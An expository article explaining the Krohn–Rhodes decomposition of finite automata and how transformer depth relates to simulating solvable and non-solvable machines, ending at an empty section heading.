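# Semigroup decompositions as a description of what sequence models compute

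## How does an automaton break into simple groups and reset machines?

A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string of symbols one at a time and updates a fixed amount of memory by a fixed rule. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem, proved in *Algebraic Theory of Machines. I* (Krohn and Rhodes, 1965), states that any such machine can be built from simple groups and reset machines. Simple groups shuffle their states and never lose information, while reset machines hold a value until an input overwrites it. The parts form a chain in which each one reads only the input and the parts before it. This decomposition is usually compared to factoring whole numbers into primes, though the comparison is only partly accurate.

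For decades the theorem was used mostly in semigroup theory and the study of formal languages. Then Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, used it to work out how many layers a transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models) needs to follow an automaton through a long input. Other researchers have since asked similar questions about recurrent networks. The layers of a neural network also form a chain without feedback, so perhaps a network that learns to imitate an automaton learns the same parts that appear in the theorem. Stating this hypothesis precisely takes some algebra, but algebra alone cannot settle it, because it is a claim about what training produces.

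### Machines as sets of maps

A *semiautomaton* has a finite set Q of states, an input alphabet Σ, and a transition function δ. If it is in state q_{t−1} and reads input σ_t, it moves to state q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t). An *automaton* is a semiautomaton plus a rule that maps states to outputs. |Q| is the number of states, and T is the length of the input sequence.

Very small machines illustrate most of the ideas. A parity counter has the states 0 and 1 and the inputs "toggle" and "do nothing", and its state records whether the number of toggles so far is odd. A flip-flop, the smallest reset machine, also has the states 0 and 1, but its inputs are "set to 0", "set to 1" and "do nothing", so its state is the value most recently set. A counter modulo n has the states 0 to n − 1 and an input that adds one, wrapping from n − 1 to 0.

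Each input to an automaton defines a map on its whole set of states. For example, "toggle" exchanges 0 and 1, and "set to 0" sends both to 0. A string of inputs composes these maps, and the machine's *transformation semigroup* is the set of all maps that strings can produce. DeDeo (2011), in *Effective Theories for Circuits and Automata*, gives an equivalent definition in which two strings count as one element if they have the same effect whatever state the machine starts in. There are only |Q|^|Q| maps from the state set Q to itself, so the semigroup is always finite, even though there are infinitely many strings. The parity counter has two maps, the flip-flop has three, and the counter modulo n has n.

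A *semigroup* is a set with an associative operation, meaning that (ab)c = a(bc). Composition of maps is always associative. A *monoid* is a semigroup with an identity, an element that changes nothing. A *group* is a monoid in which every element has an inverse. For a machine, this means that every input permutes the states and some further string undoes it. The parity counter and the counter modulo n give the cyclic groups C2 and Cn. The flip-flop does not give a group, because "set to 0" sends both states to 0 and no later input can recover which state the machine was in.

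*Aperiodic* semigroups are the opposite extreme from groups, because they contain no group except the trivial ones with a single element. Equivalently, for every element x there is some n with xⁿ = xⁿ⁺¹. A flip-flop meets this condition, since setting it to 0 twice has the same effect as setting it once. A parity counter doesn't, because every additional toggle changes its state again. Aperiodic machines can still remember quite a lot. Liu and colleagues use the example of an agent on a line of squares with a wall at each end, whose inputs are "move left if possible" and "move right if possible". After enough moves to the left, the agent reaches the wall, and further left moves change nothing.

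In 1965, Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that a language, meaning a set of strings, is *star-free* exactly when the smallest automaton that recognises it is finite and has an aperiodic semigroup. A star-free language can be built from single letters using only union, concatenation and complement, without the star operator, which means "repeat this any number of times". For example, "some a comes before some b" is star-free, but "the number of a's is even" is not, and neither is any other condition that involves counting modulo a number.

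### Chains without feedback

A *cascade* is a row of machines. The first reads the input σ, and each later machine i reads a symbol that a fixed lookup table assigns to σ and the current states of machines 1 to i − 1. DeDeo gives a simple example with two parity counters. The first flips at every tick of a clock, and the second flips only if the first was at 1 when the tick came. Written as (first, second), the pair runs through 00, 10, 01, 11 and back to 00, which is counting modulo 4. If both counters instead flip at every tick, the pair alternates between 00 and 11, so the parts alone do not determine what a cascade computes.

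The algebraic form of the cascade is the *wreath product*. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, write an element of it as a pair (s, φ), where s is an operation on the first machine and φ is a table that assigns an operation on the second machine to each state of the first. It acts on a pair of states by

(z₁, z₂) · (s, φ) = (z₁ · s, z₂ · φ(z₁)).

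The second machine reads the first machine's state from before the update. For two parity counters, s has two choices and the table has four, so the wreath product has eight elements. The counter modulo 4 uses four of them.

The decomposition forbids feedback because, with feedback, flip-flops alone could build every machine, and a decomposition would be uninformative. Another of DeDeo's examples shows how feedback adds this power. A two-bit register pushes each new input bit in on the right and drops the oldest bit on the left. After two inputs, nothing it held before remains, and its semigroup contains no nontrivial group. If the outside input is replaced with the XOR of the register's own two bits (1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree), the register starting from 01 goes to 11, then 10, then back to 01, which makes it a counter modulo 3. Feedback can therefore build a counter from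 parts that don't retain their earlier contents, and ordinary digital hardware relies on this.

### Splitting a group into layers

A group G can be split using a *normal subgroup*, which is a subgroup N with gNg⁻¹ = N for every g in G. The elements of G then fall into blocks of the form gN, which multiply consistently and form the *quotient group* G/N. In the counter modulo 4, {0, 2} is a normal subgroup, the blocks are "even" and "odd", and the quotient is a parity counter. The quotient can run without tracking the position within each block, so it is the natural first stage of a cascade. *The Krohn-Rhodes Theorem and Local Divisors* (Diekert, Kufleitner and Steinberg, 2011) gives the general construction. For any normal subgroup N, a cascade with G/N first and N second simulates G, and the second stage receives a correction in N that depends on the current block.

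A *simple group* has no normal subgroup except itself and the identity, so it cannot be split further. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) lists two kinds, the cyclic groups of prime order and the non-commutative simple groups. By the Jordan–Hölder theorem, splitting a finite group completely always yields the same list of simple factors. A group is *solvable* if it can be built from commutative layers. For a finite group, this means that every simple factor is a cyclic group of prime order. An automaton is solvable if all the groups in its semigroup are solvable.

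The smallest non-commutative group is S3, the six permutations of three objects. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with a program fragment in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*. The variables x, y and z start as 0, 1 and 2. The program swaps x with y, then y with z, then x with y again, which leaves x equal to 2.

The swaps can be simulated by moving the values directly, or by two commutative layers that track a direction d and the first entry k. Every arrangement of 0, 1, 2 either rises by 1 at each step modulo 3, as 1, 2, 0 does, or falls by 1, as 2, 1, 0 does. If d is +1 for rising and −1 for falling, the arrangement is (k, k + d, k + 2d) modulo 3. Any swap reverses the sign of d. Swapping y with z leaves k unchanged, while swapping x with y replaces k by k + d, using the value of d from before the swap.

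| Input | d | k | x, y, z |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | +1 | 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| swap x and y | −1 | 1 | 1, 0, 2 |
| swap y and z | +1 | 1 | 1, 2, 0 |
| swap x and y | −1 | 2 | 2, 1, 0 |

The automaton splits into two layers. The first stores the direction, d, as a swap bit that records whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even and ignores all other inputs. The second stores the first entry, k, as a counter modulo 3 that adds +1, −1 or 0 depending on the input and the swap bit. Each layer only adds, and additions commute, so the order of the inputs matters only because the counter reads the swap bit. The swap bit has to come first because k can't be updated without knowing d. In group terms, the rotations form a normal subgroup, C3, with quotient C2, while the subgroup containing a single swap and the identity is not normal.

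S4, the group of permutations of four objects, still splits into a swap bit, then a rotation modulo 3, then a last layer of two independent bits. S5, the group for five objects, also has a swap bit, but removing it leaves A5, the group of the 60 even permutations. A5 is not commutative, and it is simple, so it cannot be split further.

A counting argument shows that A5 has no normal subgroups except the identity and A5 itself. A normal subgroup that contains a permutation n must also contain gng⁻¹ for every g in the group, so it is a union of conjugacy classes. In A5 these classes have sizes 1, 12, 12, 15 and 20. A normal subgroup must include the identity, which is the class of size 1, and its size must divide 60. Adding other classes to the identity gives sizes of 13, 16, 21, 25, 28 and so on, and none of these divides 60 until all five classes are included. A5 therefore can't be decomposed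 into a coarser machine that runs first and a second machine that depends on it, and it has no commutative layer to separate out.

A5 is the smallest non-solvable group. William Burnside showed that a group is solvable if at most two different primes divide its size, and Walter Feit and John Thompson showed that every group of odd size is solvable. Krohn and Rhodes used both results to determine, in important cases, which machines can be built from only counters, delays and small reset parts.

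### A machine that forgets

Groups never lose information, so their cascades are fairly simple. Decomposition is harder when a machine combines counting with resets. For example, a machine with states 0 and 1 and the inputs "toggle" and "set to 0" is not a group, because "set to 0" is a reset, and it is not aperiodic, because "toggle" swaps the two states.

A one-bit machine with the inputs "toggle" and "set to 0" can be built as a cascade of two parts, both starting at 0. The first is a parity counter p, which flips at every toggle and keeps its value at every "set to 0". The second is a one-bit memory m, which keeps its value at every toggle and copies p at every "set to 0". The state of the original machine is p XOR m.

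| Input | p | m | State = p XOR m |
|---|---|---|---|
| toggle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| toggle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| toggle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| toggle | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This works for any input string. A toggle flips p and leaves m unchanged, so their XOR flips. A reset makes m equal to p, so the XOR becomes 0. The memory m receives only a flip-flop's inputs, because "copy p" means "set to 0" when p is 0 and "set to 1" when p is 1.

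Every "set to 0" erases the effect of earlier inputs on the original machine, but p is the parity of all the toggles since the beginning. Suppose a second run has one extra toggle at the very start. From the first reset on, the original machine is in the same state in both runs. In the cascade, p differs between the runs at every step and m differs at every step after the first reset, and these differences cancel in the XOR. A person doing the task by hand would probably look back to the last "set to 0" and count the toggles since then, which gives the same answers without tracking the old parity. So two mechanisms can have the same inputs and outputs even though only one of them contains the parts of this cascade.

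DeDeo suggests reading the top of a cascade as a coarse but accurate description of the whole machine. This works for the counter modulo 4, where the first bit shows whether the count is odd, but it does not work here. Each value of p occurs with both states, depending on m, so p alone gives no information about the state.

### Division, and the theorem itself

The cascade has four combined states and the machine has two. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both stand for state 0, and the other two pairs stand for state 1. The cascade simulates the machine rather than containing it as a piece. The exact term for this relation is *division*. A semigroup S divides a semigroup T if S is a quotient of a subsemigroup of T.

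The quotient here merges elements in a way that respects the operation. *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata* (Zimmermann, 2020) uses the example of the integers, where merging all numbers that differ by a multiple of n leaves the remainders 0 to n − 1, which can still be added, modulo n.

For the toggle-and-reset machine, the wreath product of the parity counter and the flip-flop has 2 × 3² = 18 operations. The inputs "toggle" and "set to 0" generate a subsemigroup of only six. Some of these six act differently on p and m but have the same effect on p XOR m. Merging those with the same effect leaves four operations, which are all the possible maps from the machine's two states to themselves.

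Liu and colleagues state the same relation for automata without the algebra. There is a function W from the combined states of the cascade to the states of the machine such that running the cascade and then applying W gives the machine's state at every step. In the example, W is XOR.

In the version of Diekert and colleagues, the Krohn–Rhodes theorem reads as follows. Let (X, M) be a finite set of states X with a monoid M of operations acting on it. Then (X, M) divides a wreath product

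(X₁, M₁) ≀ … ≀ (Xₙ, Mₙ)

in which each factor is either the flip-flop or a pair (G, G), where G is a nontrivial simple group that divides M. The notation (G, G) means the group treated as a machine whose states are its own elements.

The last condition, that G divides M, means that the cascade needs only simple groups already present in the machine. An aperiodic machine therefore needs only flip-flops, and a proof of Schützenberger's theorem can start from this fact.

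Krohn and Rhodes also proved a converse: if a simple group divides a cascade, it divides one of the components. Flip-flops connected without feedback therefore cannot count modulo 2, and a cascade of counters and flip-flops, however long, cannot simulate a machine that contains A5. The flip-flop is irreducible in the same sense. DeDeo points out that the resulting catalogue is lopsided, with infinitely many irreducible kinds of reversible behaviour but only the flip-flop for irreversible behaviour.

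The theorem cannot be strengthened to replace division with embedding for all finite semigroups, although it can for groups, since every finite group embeds in a wreath product of its simple factors. The toggle-and-reset machine is a counterexample. Its semigroup consists of all the maps from a two-element set to itself. Diekert and colleagues note that whenever the semigroup of all maps on a set embeds in a semidirect product (the construction underlying the wreath product), it embeds in one of the two factors. If the machine's semigroup embedded in a cascade of simple groups and flip-flops, applying this result repeatedly would embed it in parallel copies of a single component. This is impossible because the semigroup contains both resets and a toggle, while copies of a group contain no resets and copies of a flip-flop contain no toggle. The cascade therefore needs extra states to separate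 the two behaviours.

### The idea of the proof

Krohn and Rhodes used induction on the size of the semigroup, with three cases that take some work to separate. The proof by Diekert and colleagues is shorter and is based on a visual intuition.

Suppose an input c merges some states. Occurrences of c divide every input string into stretches without c. One machine tracks n, the combined effect of the inputs since the last c, and restarts at each c. A second machine remembers only p, the state the automaton was in just after the last c. The present state is the result of applying n to p. When another c arrives, the second machine reads n from the first and updates p by applying n and then c.

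Both machines are simpler than the original. The first treats c only as a signal to restart rather than an operation, and the second has fewer states because c merged some. Before the first c there is no p, so the first machine stores the state itself. Repeating the step eventually eliminates all the inputs that merge some states without merging them all, leaving machines in which every input is either a permutation or a complete reset.

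The toggle-and-reset machine is the smallest interesting one of that sort, and the method with p and m works for all of them. Let g be the product of all the permutations so far, and let m be a memory that holds one state. The machine's current state is g(m), the result of applying g to m. A reset to state x stores in m the state that g carries to x. When the toggle is the only permutation, this is the "copy p" step.

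Two small steps complete the proof. The group splits along its normal subgroups, as S3 did, and a memory with many values splits into flip-flops. For example, two flip-flops can store 0, 1 or 2 if one holds 0 or 1, the other holds 0 or 2, and the larger is taken as the stored value. The theorem shows that a cascade exists, but not that it is small or unique.

### What the layers of a network do

A transformer turns each of the T input symbols into a vector and sends all the vectors through a stack of layers together. Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part. In the attention part, position t produces a query vector, and every position up to t produces a key vector and a value vector. Each key gets a score based on how close it is to the query, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output at position t is the weighted average of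 the values. Attention can spread its weight over many positions or put nearly all of it on one. The feedforward part is a small network that processes each position separately. Because an average doesn't depend on order, designers usually add some encoding of position to the vectors. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so the number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers and not on T.

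A recurrent layer does step along the sequence. It keeps a vector h, the hidden state, and updates it with each input: h_t = g(h_{t−1}, x_t). This has the form of a semiautomaton whose states are vectors, and a recurrent layer can simulate any finite automaton if g is flexible enough to hold the transition function. The cost is T steps in strict order. State-space models avoid this by making the update linear in the state. Shakerinava and colleagues write it as

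h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1} + b(x_t),

where the input chooses the matrix A and the vector b. Two updates of this form combine into a single update of the same form. A computer can therefore combine neighbouring steps, then neighbouring blocks of steps, and so on, and finish in about log T rounds. The procedure is an *associative scan*. It needs only the associative law, which is also the only law that a semigroup has to obey.

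Stacked layers of either type resemble a cascade, because each layer takes as input what the layers below it have computed and sends nothing back down. Most networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that later layers can still use the original symbols alongside the earlier results. In Liu and colleagues' constructions, these connections link the components of the cascade. Shakerinava and colleagues more cautiously describe the cascade as "loosely resembling stacked neural network layers with skip-connections".

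Nowak and colleagues turn the resemblance into a theorem by assuming that the network stores numbers with fixed precision, adds up the attention average from left to right, and has no position encodings. For each possible query, an attention head (one copy of the attention mechanism) then has a running numerator and denominator for its average. With fixed precision these can take only finitely many values, and each new symbol updates them by a fixed rule, so the head is a finite semiautomaton. The heads within a layer run side by side, the layers form a cascade, and the semigroup of the whole network lies inside a wreath product. The argument fails with position encodings, because the same symbol then acts differently at different positions and a string no longer stands for one element of a fixed semigroup. The cascade is therefore still only an analogy for the many transformers that use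 position encodings.

*Rational Transductors* (2026) describes an architecture designed around the theorem, which adds linear recurrences to a transformer. Orthogonal matrices, which are always reversible, implement the simple groups, and stochastic matrices implement the resets. The feedforward layers connect these components, and the construction does not need attention. The proof shows that for any given cascade, some setting of the weights simulates it exactly. Gradient descent may not find such a setting. For the toggle-and-reset machine, it could just as well find one where the network looks back to the last reset and never computes p.

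## How deep must a transformer be to simulate an automaton?

A recurrent network follows an automaton through T inputs in T steps, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than T. Liu and colleagues worked out how many layers a transformer needs for *simulation*, which means outputting the automaton's state after each of the T inputs, correctly for every input string. A transformer with T layers can do this the way a recurrent network does, by carrying out step t in layer t. A *shortcut* is a family of networks, one for each T, whose depth grows more slowly than T.

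The problem would be trivial without a limit on width, the number of units in a layer. A network of constant depth could memorise the answer to each of the |Σ|^T possible strings, and a network with √T layers could do √T steps in each layer by memorising the effect of every possible block of √T inputs. To exclude such solutions, Liu and colleagues look for networks whose width grows at most polynomially with T. The table gives their four theorems, where n is the number of states.

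| Automaton | Depth | Feedforward width |
|---|---|---|
| Any | log₂ T, rounded up | O(n²) |
| Solvable | O(n² log n), whatever T is | n^O(2ⁿ) + 2^O(n log n) · T |
| Line of n squares with a wall at each end | 2, whatever n and T are | O(T) |
| Non-solvable | Not constant at polynomial width, unless TC0 = NC1 | – |

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with polynomially many threshold gates, each of which checks whether at least a set number of its inputs are 1. NC1 is the class that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with two-input gates. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, but most complexity theorists expect that some problems in NC1 are not in TC0.

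### Composing maps in log T layers

The logarithmic bound comes from storing a map instead of a state at each position. In a three-state machine, for example, the vector [1 1 2] can represent the map that sends states 1 and 2 to state 1, and state 3 to state 2. Because composition is associative, attention can combine these maps with the associative scan from the previous section.

In the first layer, each position composes its own map with the map one position back. In the second layer, it composes the result with the result from two positions back, and the distance doubles in each later layer. After layer l, the map at position t covers the latest 2^l inputs, or all of them if there are fewer.

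The table shows the scan on a sequence of eight inputs for the machine that accepts "toggle" and "set to 0". "Swap" exchanges the two states, "keep" leaves them unchanged, "→0" sends both states to 0, and "→1" sends both to 1.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input's own map | swap | swap | →0 | swap | swap | swap | swap | swap |
| After layer 1 | swap | keep | →0 | →1 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
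| After layer 2 | swap | keep | →0 | →1 | →0 | →1 | keep | keep |
| After layer 3 | swap | keep | →0 | →1 | →0 | →1 | →0 | →1 |
| State, starting from 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At position 8, the first layer combines the last two toggles, which cancel, and the second layer adds two more, which also cancel. The third layer combines this result with the map from position 4, which covers inputs 1 to 4 and sends both states to 1. The reset at position 3 therefore reaches position 8 without passing through positions 5, 6 and 7 one at a time.

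Each layer l needs two attention heads, one attending to the current position and the other to the position 2^(l−1) places earlier. Liu and colleagues encode positions as points on a circle, so that a fixed rotation corresponds to a fixed distance back. The feedforward part then composes the two maps. It uses about |Q|² units, one for each pair of states (q, q′), whereas a lookup table of all pairs of maps would need |Q|^(2|Q|) entries. Each unit detects whether the earlier map sends q to q′ and, if so, outputs the state to which the later map sends q′.

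A thousand inputs therefore need 10 layers, and a million need 20. The scan works equally well for a parity counter and for A5 because it relies only on associativity. The Krohn–Rhodes decomposition is relevant only for networks whose depth does not grow with T.

### Counting and remembering in one layer

In the scan, each attention head puts nearly all its weight on one position. Attention can also spread its weight evenly over every position so far, which lets a single layer compute parity. Suppose "toggle" is encoded as 1 and "do nothing" as 0. If the attention scores are equal, the output at position t is the average of the inputs so far, which is the number of toggles divided by t.

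Liu and colleagues remove the changing divisor by adding a padding position in front of the string. At position t, the padding gets a score of log(2T − t) and every real input gets 0. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so before normalization the padding has weight 2T − t and each of the t real inputs has weight 1. The weights sum to 2T at every position, so the attention output is always the number of toggles divided by 2T.

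The feedforward part then turns the count into its remainder modulo 2. Its units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and they have no built-in way to take a remainder. The construction instead stores the answer for each total separately, using four ReLUs to make a bump that is 1 at that total and 0 at the others. A counter modulo n needs a width of 4nT for this. With a periodic activation, such as a sine, the width would not depend on T.

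The weights in this construction also grow with T, and some growth is unavoidable. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser showed in the 1980s that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity at polynomial size. Michael Hahn showed in 2020 that constant-depth transformers whose weights have a fixed bound cannot compute it either.

A flip-flop also takes one layer, but it needs attention that is concentrated on the latest write. Liu and colleagues give position j the score

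c · (j/T − [input j is "do nothing"]),

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Every write scores above 0 and every "do nothing" scores 0 or less. Among the writes, the latest scores highest. The constant c has to be about T log(|Q|T), because neighbouring positions differ by only 1/T and the softmax would otherwise mix their values. The feedforward part rounds off the small error that remains. If nothing has yet written to the memory, attention lands on a "do nothing" input, which carries the starting state as its value.

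### Joining the parts

The previous section split S3, the permutations of three objects, into a direction d and a first entry k. Two layers of attention are enough to run this cascade. The first layer counts the swaps, and its feedforward part converts the count into d and computes how much each input changes k. That change depends on the value of d before the swap, which the network can recover because every swap reverses the sign of d. The second layer adds up the changes, and its feedforward part takes the sum modulo 3 to get k. For the three swaps in the earlier example, the changes are +1, 0 and +1, so k correctly becomes 1, 1 and then 2.

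The general version splits a group into a normal subgroup N and a quotient H. In the simplest case (a *semidirect product*), the elements are pairs (g, h) with g in N and h in H, and they multiply by the rule

(g, h) · (g′, h′) = (g φ_h(g′), hh′),

where φ_h is a relabelling of N that depends on h. For S3, φ_h changes the sign of a rotation when h is a swap. Multiplying out a long sequence, with the latest input on the left, gives an N part of

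g_t · φ_{h_t}(g_{t−1}) · φ_{h_t h_{t−1}}(g_{t−2}) · …

The relabelling of each early term depends on all the inputs after it, which makes this expression look awkward to compute in parallel. Liu and colleagues remove that dependence by applying the inverse of φ_{H_t} to the whole expression, where H_i is the running product h_i…h_1. The term for input i then becomes φ_{H_i}⁻¹(g_i), which depends only on inputs up to i. The network can therefore compute all the running products H_i, relabel each g_i at its own position, multiply the results together, and apply φ_{H_t} to the product.

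The recipe needs as many layers as N and H need together, plus two for relabelling. S3 therefore takes four layers and S4 takes seven, the same number the scan takes for 100 inputs. The relabelling layers don't use attention, so they can be merged into neighbouring feedforward parts. That leaves two attention layers for S3 and three for S4, one for each commutative layer of the group.

Some groups don't split as semidirect products of smaller groups. Examples are the counter modulo 4 and the eight-element quaternion group, which is the smallest non-commutative one. For these groups, the network runs |H| copies of N side by side and uses H to rearrange them, which is the wreath product again. The copies add width but no depth, so a solvable group G takes at most 3 log₂ |G| layers, since each simple factor at least doubles the size of the group.

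Resets need one more idea. Suppose every input is either a permutation or a complete reset. The network first computes the running product of all the permutations, ignoring resets. An attention head then finds the latest reset and fetches two things from it, the state x that it set and the running product at that moment. If g is the running product now and g_r is the one at the reset, the current state is

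(g · g_r⁻¹)(x).

The inverse cancels everything before the reset. On the toggle-and-reset machine, the network computes the parity of all toggles since the start and compares it with the parity at the latest "set to 0". It therefore tracks p, the parity counter that looked redundant in the previous section. A transformer can compute this single running total more easily than a separate total for each stretch between resets.

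In the full cascade, the vector at each position has a separate block of coordinates for each component machine and another for the original input. Residual connections carry these blocks unchanged from layer to layer, so a later feedforward part can read them and look up the next machine's input. The cascade is defined using the earlier machines' states from before the current input, which an attention head can retrieve from one position back.

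### The price of constant depth

This construction uses a version of the Krohn–Rhodes theorem that gives a cascade of up to 2^|Q| machines in at most |Q| levels. Machines on the same level run in parallel. The group within a machine can have as many as |Q|! elements, so simulating it can take on the order of |Q| log |Q| layers. Multiplying this by |Q| levels gives the transformer's depth bound of O(|Q|² log |Q|).

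The full bound is 3|Q|² log₂ |Q| + 7|Q| layers, which is 26 for a machine with two states and about 209 for one with five. The scan needs that many layers only if the input has more than 2²⁵ symbols (about 34 million) for two states, or more than about 2²⁰⁸ for five. So on inputs of any realistic length, the theorem for all automata guarantees a shallower network than the theorem for solvable ones.

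The widths are worse, because the feedforward part that connects the machines may need a unit for every combination of their states, for each input symbol. With five states and 32 component machines, there are 5³² combinations, or about 2 × 10²². Another part of the width grows in proportion to T, because the counters store their remainders. This construction does not meet Liu and colleagues' original goal of a width polynomial in both |Q| and T.

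These figures are worst cases, and many machines need far fewer layers. Parity needs one layer, and S3 needs at most four. The theorem shows that the depth required to simulate a solvable machine need not grow with T, but its formula is too loose to predict how many layers a particular machine needs. Predicting that number requires the machine's own decomposition, and even that can overestimate the depth.

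### A line with walls

The general construction most clearly overestimates the depth needed for an agent on a line of squares with a wall at each end, which Liu and colleagues call a *gridworld*. This automaton is aperiodic, so its cascade needs only flip-flops. The construction still works through the cascade's levels one after another, with up to three layers for each. For nine squares, it could take 26 layers.

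Two layers of attention are enough to simulate an agent moving along a line of any length with a wall at each end. A move into a wall has no effect, so adding up all the moves can give the wrong square. Starting from the last time the agent was at a wall and adding up the moves since then gives the right one. Liu and colleagues found a way to identify such a moment using only running sums that ignore the walls.

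Take a line with squares 0 to 3 and an agent that starts on square 0.

| Input | right | right | right | right | left | left | right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum ignoring walls | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| True square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

We find the agent's final square by going back from the end until the sums have taken four different values, one for each square on the line. Here that takes us back to the first input, and the values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The highest value, 4, occurred more recently than the lowest, 1, so the agent was at the right-hand wall when the sum was 4. The sum has since fallen by one, so the agent is one square from that wall, on square 2.

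The method works because each wall can shift the agent's position relative to the sum in only one direction. A blocked move to the left lowers the sum without moving the agent, which leaves the agent further right relative to the sum. Suppose a line has n squares and the sum rose by n − 1 from its lowest value to a later highest value. If the right-hand wall blocked no moves during that time, the agent moved at least n − 1 squares to the right overall, so it must have ended at that wall. If the wall did block a move, the agent was at the wall at that moment. From the last blocked move there until the highest sum, the agent moved at least as far right overall as the sum rose, so it also ended at the wall.

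After the highest sum, the sums stay strictly between the highest and lowest values. This range is too narrow for the agent to touch either wall, so ordinary addition gives its square from then on. The same argument applies with left and right swapped when the lowest sum came last. For short strings, the algorithm adds left moves at the front, which don't affect an agent at square 0.

The transformer's first attention layer computes the sums the same way it counts toggles. The second layer has 2n − 1 heads, one for each difference from −(n − 1) to n − 1. Each head attends to the latest position whose sum differs from the current one by that amount, which is a flip-flop lookup with an extra condition. The last feedforward part compares these positions, identifies the wall and calculates the square. The theorem's depth of two assumes that this part can take the maximum or minimum of several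 numbers in one operation (*max-pooling*). Without that operation, the feedforward part needs either about log n layers of its own or a width exponential in n.

The two-layer network is faster because it computes a sum that isn't in the machine. This sum can reach T, while the agent has only n positions. No cascade of flip-flops for the line contains such a counter, but attention can add up an entire string in one layer. Liu and colleagues note that gridworlds are an extreme case for the standard method of constructing Krohn–Rhodes cascades, and they leave open which other machines have similarly shallow solutions. A simple machine can thus have a much shallower solution than its decomposition suggests, which matters for any attempt to infer a network's algorithm from the algebra. Some of the networks that Liu and colleagues trained on this task had attention patterns resembling the two-layer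 construction.

### Why A5 is the threshold

The obstacle to constant depth for non-solvable machines comes from David Barrington's 1986 theorem that multiplying permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. The proof turns a Boolean formula into a list of permutations whose product shows whether the formula is true.

Each instruction in the list reads one bit and supplies one permutation if the bit is 1 and another if it is 0. The list represents a formula f by a permutation σ if the product of the supplied permutations is σ when f is true and the identity when f is false. A one-bit formula needs only one instruction. Multiplying the product by σ⁻¹ gives a representation of "not f", because the result is the identity when f is true and σ⁻¹ when f is false.

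The hard step, AND, uses a *commutator*, a product of the form στσ⁻¹τ⁻¹. Let f and g be formulas represented by σ and τ. The list for "f and g" joins the lists for f with σ, g with τ, f with σ⁻¹, and g with τ⁻¹, in that order. If f is false, only τ and τ⁻¹ remain, and they cancel. If g is false, σ and σ⁻¹ cancel. If both are true, the product is στσ⁻¹τ⁻¹, which differs from the identity exactly when σ and τ do not commute. This construction therefore cannot compute even one AND in a commutative group.

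A larger formula has ANDs inside ANDs, so the commutator for an inner AND must be usable in the commutator for the outer one. In A5, take the cycles σ = (1 2 3 4 5) and τ = (1 3 5 4 2), where each number goes to the next and the last goes back to the first. Applying the leftmost permutation first, their commutator is (1 3 2 5 4), which is another cycle through all five objects. Relabelling the objects turns a list for one such cycle into a list of the same length for any other, so the construction can continue to any depth.

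Every AND uses two copies of the list for each of its parts, so a formula of depth d needs at most 4^d instructions. If d is c log₂ m for an input of m bits, this is m^(2c), which is polynomial. OR can be built from AND and NOT, since "f or g" is the same as "not (not f and not g)". Every problem in NC1 therefore becomes a product of polynomially many elements of A5, each found by reading one input bit. If constant-depth threshold circuits could compute such products, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the class of problems they solve would equal NC1.

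In any solvable group, repeatedly taking commutators of commutators leaves only the identity after some fixed number of rounds, which limits how deeply the ANDs can be nested. All commutators in S3 are rotations, and rotations commute with each other, so the commutator of two commutators is the identity. In S4, the commutators generate the even permutations, whose commutators generate a group of four elements that all commute, so a third round leaves only the identity.

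Taking commutators repeatedly never reduces A5 to the identity. The subgroup generated by a group's commutators is always normal, and A5 has no normal subgroups apart from the identity and itself. Because A5 is not commutative, its commutators must generate all of A5. Every other non-solvable finite group also contains a nontrivial subgroup that is generated by its own commutators, and a similar argument works for it. Solvability lets the layered construction reach constant depth, and it also prevents Barrington's construction from working.

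To connect transformers to circuits, Liu and colleagues consider networks of constant depth and polynomial width that store each number with O(log T) bits. Most operations in such a network combine a few short numbers at one position, and circuits of polynomial size can encode the answers. Attention also adds up T numbers, and John Reif and Stephen Tate had shown that threshold circuits can do this in constant depth. The transformer therefore belongs to TC0. If it could simulate a non-solvable automaton for every T, TC0 would equal NC1. Stricter limits on precision give different bounds.

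The theorem rules out constant depth, but it doesn't prove that depth must be as large as log T. Each layer could combine about log T maps instead of two, using a lookup table with an entry for every combination. For a fixed machine, the table's size is polynomial in T, and the depth falls to about log T / log log T. The tables would be enormous in practice, but their existence means that the logarithmic bound, which Liu and colleagues call optimal, is optimal only in the sense that depth must grow with T.

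### Five states are enough

A non-solvable automaton can have just five states. The group A5 consists of permutations of five objects, and a machine that tracks where one of those objects goes has five states and A5 as its transformation semigroup. Liu and colleagues give 60 as the number of states in the smallest non-solvable automaton. That is the number of elements of A5, which is the right count for a machine whose state is the full running product.

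Every automaton with at most four states is solvable. Any group in its transformation semigroup permutes at most four states, so it is a subgroup of S4, and every subgroup of S4 is solvable. The smallest non-solvable automaton therefore has five states.

The smaller, five-state machine is no easier to simulate in terms of depth. In Barrington's construction, the final product is either the identity or a cycle that moves every object, so following one object is enough to distinguish them. A network can also recover the whole permutation by running five copies of the five-state machine in parallel, one from each starting state. This multiplies the width by five and adds at most a final lookup.

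### Is TC0 different from NC1?

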